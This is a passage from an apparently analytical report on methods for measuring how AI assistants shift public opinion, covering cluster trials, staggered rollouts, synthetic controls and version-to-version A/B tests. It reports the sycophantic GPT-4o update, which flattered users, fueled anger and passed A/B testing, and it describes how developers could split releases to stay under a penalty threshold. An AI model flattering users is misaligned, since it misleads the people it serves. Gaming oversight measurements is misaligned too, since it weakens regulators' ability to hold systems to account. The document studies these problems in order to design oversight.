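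The model of Eckles and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If a person's influence spreads evenly over a population divided into 1,000 equal groups, only a thousandth of it stays within that person's own group. Groups would have to be as large as countries, each with its own newspapers and language, to contain most of it. There are too few countries for a useful randomized experiment, and comparisons between places without random assignment have other problems.

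The guarantee that grouping never increases bias also fails if some influence is negative. Suppose a person's own AI use adds 3 points to their support, AI use by others in their community adds 2.4, and a backlash against AI-written posts from elsewhere subtracts 2.4. The total effect is 3 points. A holdout would measure it exactly, but a trial of communities would give an estimate of 5.4.

### How many communities a trial needs

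People in the same community tend to resemble each other, so surveying 200 of them provides less information than surveying 200 people from all over the country. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in answers that lies between communities. For a yes-or-no question with 50% support, a correlation of 0.02 means that support differs between communities by a standard deviation of about 7 points. The number of people needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

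design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed per community and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.02, this is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. Detecting a 1-point difference took 39,200 people per group when researchers assigned individuals. It now takes about 195,200, or 976 communities in each arm of the trial.

Surveying more people in each community would not help much. Even if the researchers surveyed everyone in very large communities, they would still need 39,200 × 0.02 = 784 communities per arm, because chance differences between communities would remain. Ugander and Yin reach a similar result for networks, where random error never disappears if the number of groups stays fixed while the population grows. In their example, a lottery happens to put users on the US East Coast in one arm and those on the West Coast in the other,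 so any regional difference looks like an effect of the product.

Merging neighboring towns keeps more ties inside each group, which reduces bias, but leaves fewer groups to assign, which increases random error. On partisan questions, the correlation within communities is probably higher than 0.02, since people with similar politics often live near each other. At 0.1, detecting a 1-point difference would require about 4,100 communities per arm. Surveys before the trial would reduce the number of communities needed, because researchers could pair communities with similar opinions and assign one of each pair to get the assistant.

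Larger effects can be detected with far fewer communities. The 5.4-point gap in the running example requires only about 34 per arm. But a penalty depends on the size of the effect, and 34 communities per arm would show little more than that a gap exists. Researchers would need around 480 per arm to estimate the gap to within 1 point in either direction with 95% confidence.

### Trials in whole schools or villages

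The most promising places for a trial that gives AI assistants to whole communities are schools and villages whose social networks have few connections to each other. Chin lists several randomized experiments in such settings. One tested an anti-conflict program in New Jersey middle schools, with 56 separate school networks and 24,191 students. Others studied weather insurance for farmers in rural China and public health measures in Honduran villages. None concerned AI, but a trial of assistants could use the same kinds of groups.

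In a trial the size of the New Jersey study, with 28 schools in each arm, 200 students surveyed per school and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, researchers could reliably detect a difference in support of about 6 points. They might therefore miss the 5.4-point gap in the running example, even though assistants have changed public opinion considerably in that example.

Such a trial would also have to ask about political opinions, preferably before the lottery. A project that measures only test scores or farm incomes cannot show whether assistants change political views. In schools, it would be worth surveying parents too. If parents who had never used an assistant changed their views after their children got one, the difference from parents at control schools would be entirely spillover.

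As in a holdout, people in the control communities may find another assistant, so the communities in a trial may differ only in how much they use AI. This is less of a problem in places where few people have access, but residents there may respond differently from people in countries where use is nearly universal.

Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people who get an assistant in each community. Chin describes designs in which one lottery sets each community's share and a second picks the individuals. Suppose some communities in the running example have no users and others have 80%, with 60% of contacts still inside the community. Support among non-users in the 80% communities would be 4 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 1.9 points higher than in the communities with no users, and this difference directly measures local spillover. A gradual rollout instead varies the share over time, across the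 whole population at once.

### Extrapolating from a gradual rollout

Companies often release a product in stages to catch faults early. LinkedIn, for example, might give a new feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, show how to estimate the total effect from such a schedule without knowing who influences whom. The developer picks the users for each stage at random and records the average outcome of the whole population, including people who don't yet have the product. If x is the share who do, the method assumes that this average follows a polynomial:

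F(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c_βx^β

The total effect is F(1) − F(0). The degree β is the largest number of people whose use has a combined effect beyond what each adds separately. If every contact's use adds a fixed amount, as in the running example, β is 1 and the curve is a straight line. For a chat room that holds up to five people, β might be 5. A polynomial of degree β has β + 1 unknown coefficients, so the developer needs β + 1 measurements. Cortez and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is right on average if the degree is correct and one measurement comes from before the rollout, at 0%.

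In the running example, average support is 52.7% when 10% of people have an assistant and 53.4% when 20% do. A straight line through these two points gives 52% support at zero adoption and 59% at full adoption, both of which are correct. The 7-point difference includes all spillover, whether from national media or any other source. No other experiment so far has recovered the whole effect.

The method magnifies every error. Suppose each stage has a standard error of 0.5 points, which requires a new survey of about 10,000 people each time. The difference between two stages then has a standard error of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 points. Dividing by 0.1 to get the slope raises the standard error to 7.1 points, as large as the effect, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 21 points. Reducing the standard error of the slope to 1 point would require about 500,000 answers at each stage.

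Unrelated events cause a similar problem. If news about the policy raises support by 0.5 points between the two stages, the estimated total effect rises by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points, from 7 to 12. The table shows how both errors depend on the stages and the assumed curve, assuming a standard error of 0.5 points at each stage and a trend of 0.5 points from each stage to the next.

| Stages measured | Assumed curve | Standard error of the total effect | Error from the trend |
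|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | straight line | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% and 20% | straight line | 7.1 points | 5 points |
| 0%, 10% and 20% | degree 2 | 49 points | 5 points |

The last row shows why analysts would like to assume a straight line, but that assumption can bias the estimate. Suppose spillover grows with the square of adoption, so that average support is 52 + 3x + 4x². The true total effect is still 7 points, but a straight line through the 10% and 20% stages gives only 4.2. The degree-2 curve gives the right answer on average, but its standard error is 49 points. When the true degree is unknown, Cortez and colleagues recommend erring toward a low one, accepting some bias to avoid errors this large.

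They also suggest a correction for trends. While most people are still unaffected by the product, the developer can measure how their outcomes change over time and subtract that change. For opinion, this could remove the spillover the rollout was meant to capture. In the running example, spillover alone moves non-users from 52.4% to 52.8% between the two stages. Subtracting their 0.4 points from the overall rise of 0.7 leaves 0.3, and the estimated total effect falls to 3 points, which is again only the direct effect.

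A newer design reduces the random error by concentrating the rollout. In *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) simulate a developer who is willing to give a product to 15% of people. The developer chooses 40% of the population and raises the share among them to 37.5%, which leaves a shorter extrapolation to 100% than stopping at 15% everywhere. This introduces a bias because some people have contacts both inside and outside the chosen population. If no effects are negative, the bias makes the estimate too low. Choosing whole communities reduces the bias, but people in one community resemble each other, so the chosen communities may be a poor sample of the country. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues find that the design helps most when the assumed curve has a high degree.

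Both rollout methods also assume that each stage's effects have fully appeared when the developer measures them. If stages last a week and spillover takes a month, the developer would again measure little more than the direct effect of 3 points. Shirani and Bayati (2023) propose a method for predicting the eventual effect in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*. They model each person's outcome as a response to everyone's earlier outcomes, estimate how the average changes from one period to the next, and use this to predict where it would settle if everyone had the product. The method doesn't require knowing who influences whom, but they tested it only on simulated data. It also treats the strength of influence between any two people as a random draw from one common distribution, which may fit friends and colleagues better than a few newspapers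 with millions of readers. A slower rollout would give effects more time to appear, but unrelated events would also have more time to change opinion.

### When most people already use an assistant

Adoption of the main AI assistants has already passed 20% in many countries. A developer could still survey the public as adoption climbs from 80% to 90%, and in the running example it would find 57.6% and then 58.3%. Extending a straight line through these points back to 0% adoption gives the right baseline of 52%, but with a standard error of 6 points. If the survey result also rose by half a point between the surveys for unrelated reasons, the estimated baseline would fall to 48%.

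More data would reduce the random error, but the shape of the curve at low adoption would remain unknown. Suppose spillover reaches its full 4 points once half of the population uses assistants and doesn't grow after that, perhaps because by then AI-edited text is everywhere. Support is then 58.4% at 80% adoption and 58.7% at 90%. Extending the line through these points back to zero adoption gives a baseline of 56%, which is 4 points too high, and a total effect of 3 points instead of 7. Surveys taken entirely above 80% cannot reveal the mistake, because the curve is straight there. Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that low-degree polynomials generally don't fit effects that level off or begin only past a threshold.

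Late adopters also select themselves, but the method requires them to be chosen at random. If people start using assistants because a political crisis has made them want more news, the crisis changes both adoption and opinion, and the line between the two surveys reflects the effects of both the crisis and the assistants.

Even when nearly everyone uses assistants, a developer can still randomize new features. Suppose it adds a daily news briefing that raises support by 0.5 points among people who read it and by another 0.5 points through other people's use. Because nobody has the briefing at the start, the developer can roll it out gradually or assign it to whole communities. If 60% of people's contacts are within their own community, the difference in support between communities with and without the briefing would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 1,525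 communities per arm. Both arms would still have the assistant itself, so its 7-point effect would cancel out. The trial could provide a basis for a penalty on the briefing, but its baseline would be 59% support in a world where everyone already uses AI.

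## Comparisons between places and between topics

Researchers who cannot control who gets an assistant cannot run community trials or planned rollouts, but they can use existing differences in AI's influence. Countries have adopted assistants at different speeds, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. Assistants also favor one side on some topics and neither side on others. Researchers can use the places or topics that AI has affected least to estimate what would have happened in the rest without AI.

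The standard tool is the synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected units (the donor pool) that matches the affected unit's past. It estimates what would have happened to that unit had it not been affected.

### How the algorithm chooses its weights

Economists developed the synthetic control method to study events that affect one large unit, such as a tobacco control program that California adopted in 1988. In earlier studies of this kind, researchers chose the comparison by judgment, whereas this method calculates it. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) gives the example of an earlier study that compared Miami's unemployment after the large Cuban migration of 1980 with the average of four other American cities.

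The algorithm gives each donor j a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. Among all such weights, it picks those that minimize the distance between the affected unit and the weighted average before the event:

distance = √ Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

Here Xₕ₁ is the affected unit's value on predictor h, for example its support for a policy in a given year, Xₕⱼ is donor j's value, and vₕ sets how much that predictor counts. The analyst then keeps the weights fixed and carries the average forward past the event:

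estimated effect at time t = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

where Y is the outcome. The table applies this to the running example, with three invented donor countries that have no AI assistants.

| Support for the policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After assistants reach everyone in the affected country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 48% | 49% | 50% | 59% |
| Donor A | 40% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Donor B | 56% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
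| Donor C | 60% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 48% | 49% | 50% | 52% |

The average of A and B matches the affected country exactly, although neither resembles it individually. C gets no weight because any share of it would worsen the match. The synthetic control ends at 52%, so the estimated effect is 59 − 52 = 7 points, which is correct.

The limits on the weights keep the estimate within the range of the donors. If the affected country had started at 65%, no weighted average of these three could have matched it, and the analyst would know the method doesn't apply. Abadie adds that usually only a few donors receive any weight, so readers can judge whether those donors make a sensible comparison.

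To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the analyst runs the same calculation on each donor as if the event had happened there. Any gap in these placebo runs is prediction error. Some donors are hard to match even before the event, so analysts usually divide each unit's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before it. If r of the n donors have a ratio at least as large as the affected unit's, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). With ten donor countries, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 9%, however large the effect. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 donors.

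### What has to be true

The gap equals the effect only if the event did not affect the donors, a condition Abadie includes in the definition of the donor pool. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* adds that the donors must resemble the affected region on the variables used for matching.

The match also has to cover a long period. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) quotes Abadie's warning that when there are few periods before the event, a close match can happen by chance. The three years in the table would be far too few in practice, because with dozens of donors, some combination would fit almost any three numbers.

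The comparison requires that people did not change their behavior in anticipation of the event, and that nothing else afterward influenced only the affected unit or only its donors. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) therefore includes a checklist item on whether researchers removed donors that had similar policies or separate shocks at the same time.

### Italy without ChatGPT

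Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the block in late April. Unlike a withdrawal experiment, a national ban also reduces spillover. The studies of this ban are about programmers' work rather than public opinion, but they show how a comparison between places can go wrong.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Their overall activity on the site did not change significantly.

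The recovery may have come from people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries using a variant of synthetic control that models the trends those countries share, instead of choosing weights under Abadie's restrictions. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52.2 points higher than predicted on a 100-point index, and they averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9.4%. The model was fitted to only three weeks of working days before the ban, which is short by Abadie's standard, but such a sudden jump in VPN searches is hard to explain by anything other than the ban.

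Some Italians kept using ChatGPT during Italy's ban, so the ban only partly shows what happens without it. Suppose a country in the running example has 20% adoption when its government bans assistants. If everyone complied and all effects disappeared at once, support would fall by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 points. If half of the users evaded the ban, it would fall by 0.7 points. Any effect that persisted after people lost access would make the drop even smaller.

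Later studies disagree about what the ban did to programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used data on more than 36,000 people. They found that less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two business days of the ban. Their explanation is that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down. Experienced users' overall output barely changed, but over four days they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

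Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by about 15% among novices. The two teams used different periods, comparison countries and measures of output. They also defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half of their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues counted the newest quarter of users. The longer period is the better guide to lasting effects, because the few days around a surprise ban include a lot of disruption. But reasonable choices of method can reverse the sign of an effect even on code, which is easy to count, so an estimate for public opinion from a single ban would deserve little confidence.

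Bonabi and colleagues acknowledge that VPN use makes the ban's measured effect too small. To check how much, they repeated the analysis using only the ban's first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and got similar results. This is weak reassurance, because searches for VPNs jumped on the ban's first working day.

They also argue that Italians had no rival general-purpose assistant to switch to, because Google's Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude until May 2024. Rivals are now easy to find, so researchers would learn little about a world without AI from a ban on a single product.

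### Fox News and votes, town by town

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) is an example of a good comparison between places for a political outcome. The conservative channel Fox News began to appear on American cable television in October 1996, and by the 2000 election 20% of the towns in the sample had it. The paper uses voting data for 9,256 towns to compare the change in the Republican vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel.

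Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had Fox News. Averaged over the country, where about 35% of households could get the channel, the effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or around 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because one audience measure counted anyone who remembered watching in the past week, while the other counted only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary.

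The comparison is convincing because cable companies, not voters, decided which towns got Fox News. AT&T Broadband had acquired a company that signed with Fox early, and it offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. After adjusting for location and the local cable service, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no link between getting Fox News and a town's earlier voting. They also found, in a kind of placebo test, that having Fox News in 2000 did not predict a shift toward Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, when the channel did not exist.

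Even here, the comparison towns were not entirely free of Fox News's influence. Twelve million satellite subscribers could watch it wherever they lived, and viewers could influence people in the next town. Both would make the measured difference too small, provided that viewers swayed their neighbors in the same direction as Fox News swayed viewers.

In countries where ChatGPT was available, almost anyone with an internet connection could sign up, so local differences in use mostly reflect who lives in a place. The closest thing to a town-by-town rollout was the delayed launch of Bard and Claude in Europe. But Europeans already had ChatGPT, so comparing places with and without those products would estimate the effect of one more provider, not of AI as a whole.

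Unlike surveys, official vote counts contain no sampling error, which helps explain how DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect half a percentage point. But most opinions never appear on a ballot, and an analyst using surveys would need tens of thousands of answers to match that precision.

### Donor countries that use assistants too

When assistants are popular everywhere, AI has also affected the countries in the donor pool. Suppose everyone in the affected country uses assistants and 60% of people in the donor countries do. Support in the donor countries is then 52 + 7 × 0.6 = 56.2%, and the estimated effect is 59 − 56.2 = 2.8 points, which reflects only the difference in adoption.

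| Adoption in donor countries | Synthetic control | Estimated effect | Penalty with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 7 points | 14 |
| 20% | 53.4% | 5.6 points | 11.2 |
| 60% | 56.2% | 2.8 points | 5.6 |
| 90% | 58.3% | 0.7 points | 1.4 |

The usual checks would not expose this error. The match before the event can be perfect because nobody had assistants yet, and placebo runs compare donors that have all shifted similarly.

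If the analyst knows each country's adoption share, dividing by the difference gives the right answer, 2.8 / 0.4 = 7 points. Unlike the gap between a holdout group and users, this figure includes spillover, because it comes from comparing whole countries with different levels of AI use. Dividing also magnifies errors, so an unrelated event that moves opinion in one country by 1 point changes the result by 2.5 points. The method assumes that each additional user has the same effect and that AI use in one country does not affect opinion in another. If half of the 4 spillover points come from international media and websites that reach all countries equally, the gap is (3 + 2) × 0.4 = 2 points, and dividing by 0.4 gives 5 points instead of 7.

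Statisticians have proposed ways to find the clean donors automatically. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024), where "interference" means spillover, fits a model to the pattern that most donors follow and treats those that depart from it as contaminated. This works when an event affects only a few donors, such as the towns next to one that raised its minimum wage. AI assistants could contaminate most donors, and the procedure might then discard the few countries that AI had barely affected.

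### Whether countries with little AI use resemble the rest

One remedy is to use only donors with very low adoption, but countries have low adoption for reasons that also affect opinion. Many such donors remain, since Microsoft estimates that less than a fifth of the world's working-age population uses AI. Some are poor or have limited internet access. In others, the government or the provider blocks the service. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was not accessible, though China has popular assistants of its own. A weighted average of these countries would be a doubtful substitute for Denmark, even if its figures happened to match Denmark's for ten years.

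Averaging very different donors can give a wrong baseline even when the average matches the affected country's past opinion exactly. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) explains that this bias appears when the relationship between past and later outcomes is not a straight line. For example, suppose a news story adds 2 points to support in a country at 50%, but 1.3 points in countries at 20% or 80%. If the affected country starts at 50%, an equal mix of a 20% country and an 80% country matches it before the story. Afterward the mix averages 51.3%, although the affected country would have reached 52% without AI. If the true effect of AI is 7 points, the estimate is 7.7.

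More similar countries avoid this bias but offer less contrast in AI use. Within the European Union, Eurostat's 2025 figures for AI use ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. If Romania could serve as Denmark's only donor, the running example would produce a gap of 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 points. Each country has its own elections and scandals, and a single one could easily move opinion by that much. Matching countries on past opinion tends to reduce the contrast further, because the countries whose opinions have moved most like Denmark's are probably its rich northern neighbors, where people also use AI a lot.

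Because of these difficulties, an analyst could defend many different donor lists, and the choice can change results dramatically, according to the same 2020 paper. A company that pays the penalty would have a reason to prefer donors with high AI use. A regulator could limit this by fixing the list in advance and checking how the estimate changes after dropping each heavily weighted donor in turn.

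A comparison between countries is useful only if adoption differs widely among otherwise similar countries and pollsters have asked the same question in all of them for years. A few groups of neighboring countries may meet these conditions for now, but they will stop meeting them as the slower adopters catch up.

### Words that ChatGPT prefers

Comparing topics instead of places does not require a population without AI. The clearest example is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether people have started to use words in conversation that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The latest version covers podcasts up to April 2026.

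The researchers asked several of OpenAI's models to improve texts written by people, then calculated which words became more common. "Delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" were among those that increased most. To find out whether people also say these words more often, the researchers transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that an audio classifier had rated as unscripted. Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a word, because speakers can't paste it from ChatGPT.

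Yakura and colleagues used other words as the donors for each word they studied. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the studied word, because those might rise or fall along with it, and kept only the half of the vocabulary that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids much. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose frequency had moved most like the studied word's over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and the algorithm chose the weights.

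In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than its synthetic control predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (confidence interval 22% to 63%). The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebo words. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, and for 13 of those the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. The other eight became less common, two of them with intervals that excluded zero. In a check that used a false, earlier release date, the average change in these words was close to zero.

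An experiment with 496 people supports this interpretation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

The rise of "delve" did not last. In a general sample of podcasts, its frequency was 35% below its synthetic control in the last six months of data (confidence interval 7% to 57% below). Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became widely known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also stopped overusing it. A penalty on changes in vocabulary would therefore depend on when they were measured, and an average over the whole period could hide a large rise and a large fall.

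ChatGPT may influence all language, including the donor words. Yakura and colleagues concede this but argue that any difference between favored and neutral words still reflects ChatGPT's preferences. That is enough to show that an influence exists, but setting a penalty also requires knowing how large it is. If ChatGPT had raised the use of the donor words by 7%, the true increase in "delve" would be 54% (1.44 × 1.07 − 1) rather than 44%.

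### Issues as donors

The same design could work for opinion. Suppose assistants lean toward a new flood barrier but are neutral on a dozen other issues. An analyst could choose weights so that the weighted average of support for those issues matches past support for the barrier, then apply the same weights to later support. The opinions would all come from the same people in the same country, so the method would work even if everyone used an assistant. In the running example, support for the barrier is 59% and the weighted average, called the synthetic control, is 52%, so the 7-point gap includes all spillover.

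If AI also affects opinion on the neutral issues, the gap excludes any effect common to all the issues. Suppose assistants raise support for every policy by 2 points because they leave people better informed. The synthetic control then ends at 54%, and the gap of 5 points is the effect of the slant alone. That may be the right basis for a penalty on how assistants answer, but a system that shifted opinion equally on every issue would incur no penalty.

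Neutral issues may be hard to find. When asked to improve posts, one of the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted them on every topic it was given. Some shifts may be small enough to ignore, and other models may differ, but to find neutral issues an analyst would have to measure the slant of every major assistant on every candidate issue and repeat the measurements after each release.

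A more serious problem is that people's beliefs are linked. If an assistant convinces someone that floods are getting worse, that person may also become more favorable to a carbon tax, even though the assistant never took a side on taxes. If support for the tax rises by 0.4 points for every point the barrier gains, it rises by 2.8 points in total. With such issues as donors, the synthetic control reaches 54.8% and the gap shrinks to 4.2 points. A link can also widen the gap. If voters think the barrier would use up money for a new hospital, support for the hospital may fall by 2.8 points as support for the barrier grows, and the gap becomes 9.8 points.

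Yakura and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem by dropping the words closest in meaning. This is harder with opinions, because the algorithm gives more weight to issues whose support has moved with support for the barrier, and people or parties often connect those issues with the barrier. Researchers studying vocabulary have thousands of candidate words, so they can discard the related ones and still find a good match. Pollsters have asked about far fewer issues with the same wording for many years.

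News creates a similar difficulty even between unrelated issues. Support for the barrier and for higher defense spending may have moved together for a decade because both fell whenever the economy was weak. If a war then breaks out and raises support for defense spending by 3 points, the barrier's synthetic control rises to 55% and the gap falls to 4 points. News also affects word frequencies, as it did for "pandemic" and "vaccine" in the podcasts during 2020 and 2021. An analyst can easily recognize and exclude such words, but almost any issue important enough for pollsters to ask about every year will be in the news at some point.

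Short experiments could help identify linked beliefs. Researchers could randomly assign some people to discuss the barrier with an assistant, then ask everyone for their views on each candidate issue. Any issue on which the two groups differ is a bad donor. These experiments would miss links that develop over years, for example when a political party adopts the barrier and its supporters change their minds about both it and the rest of the party's program.

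## Earlier model versions as the baseline

A developer can leave some people on the old version of an assistant a little longer and compare their views with those of people using the new one. Unlike comparisons between places or topics, this method doesn't need a place or topic that AI has barely affected, so it works at any level of adoption. However, it measures the effect of changing from one release to the next, not the effect of having assistants at all.

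### A test that developers already run

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test that the company runs before launching a model, along with automated tests, hands-on trials by staff and safety evaluations. A small number of users get the candidate model while the rest keep the current one. The company compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

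To measure opinion this way, a developer would only have to add survey questions. Resentment, dropout and switching to rivals should be smaller problems than in a holdout, since nobody loses the assistant. Both groups probably use AI to fill in surveys at about the same rate, so the resulting error largely cancels out.

### What the comparison estimates

Let Yₖ be average support when everyone uses version k, and let Y₀ be support without any assistants. An ideal comparison of one version with the one before it gives Yₖ − Yₖ₋₁. Over seven releases these differences add up to the total effect:

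(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + … + (Y₇ − Y₆) = Y₇ − Y₀

If each release in the running example adds 1 point, the sum is the correct 7 points. The earlier-version baseline therefore resembles stepwise inaction, which uses what would have happened if the system had skipped only its latest action. Here the action is a release. But skipping a release leaves the previous version answering questions, whereas an agent that skips an action does nothing, so the estimate leaves out any slant the two versions share.

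The first term of the sum, Y₁ − Y₀, is therefore very important. If version 1 had produced the whole 7-point effect and the next six versions had answered exactly as it did, all six comparisons would give zero. The 7 points would appear only in the first term, and there is no earlier version to compare version 1 with.

The absolute value in the penalty causes another problem. Suppose the developer corrects the slant in version 8, and support falls from 59% to 54%, the level with neutral answers. With w at 2, the developer receives a penalty of 10 for the correction but would have received none for keeping the slant.

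### Seven releases of 1 point each

A regulator would probably want to leave very small changes unpenalized. Even with 39,200 people per group, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.36 points, so two identical versions will usually appear to differ slightly. Because the penalty uses the absolute value, a difference in either direction would count.

If the regulator forgives changes under 1.5 points per release, the developer is never penalized, because each of the seven releases adds only 1 point, although the total shift deserves a penalty of 14. The rule also rewards developers for splitting up their changes. A single release that moves opinion by 3 points incurs a penalty of 6, while three releases of 1 point each incur none. Frequent releases are already normal. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, in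 about a year. At that pace, seven would take about a year and a half.

A real A/B test would find even less than 1 point. Spillover cancels out, as it does in a holdout, which leaves only the 3-point direct effect, or 3/7 ≈ 0.43 points per release. Detecting a gap one-seventh the size of the holdout's takes 49 times as many people, or about 213,000 answers per group. At the 3.1% response rate of Facebook's held-out users, the developer would have to invite almost 7 million people per group. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but the developer would have to keep the old version running for many more people than a normal test requires.

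### The GPT-4o update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed this kind of comparison, then withdrew it within days. The update was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its A/B metrics did not show the problem in enough detail. The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

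The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure reached many people.

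The test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreement. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Small changes can therefore combine badly even within one release, and testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

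OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These measures should catch more bad behavior, but none of them tracks what users come to believe.

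An opinion survey might have missed this update too. A model that agrees with everyone pushes a policy's supporters and opponents in opposite directions, which can leave average support unchanged.

### Controls that change during the study

Comparing versions also requires the old version to stay the same during the test. Critics say that an experiment on Facebook before and after the 2020 US election did not meet this condition. From September 24 to December 23, a team of academics and Meta employees replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological one, while a control group kept the standard ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), Princeton's public affairs school. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. The team concluded that algorithms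 may not be the root cause of trends such as rising polarization.

In the *Science* letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Meta had altered the control group's feed during the experiment. The company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. Using a separate dataset from Meta, the critics found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views in the ranked feed after the election.

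The ranked feed contained 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained 0.591 / 0.76 = 78% as much as the chronological feed, and the reported difference of 40.9% would shrink to 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The estimate is also rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently.

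The public still does not know when most of the 63 measures were active. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) discusses a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which describes 12 of them. For example, Facebook demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud but stopped on November 30, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, so the control feed changed again during the study.

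Jackson reports that the researchers behind the experiment stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* excerpts a press report in which Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. The editor of *Science* said no correction was warranted but readers should know of the concerns.

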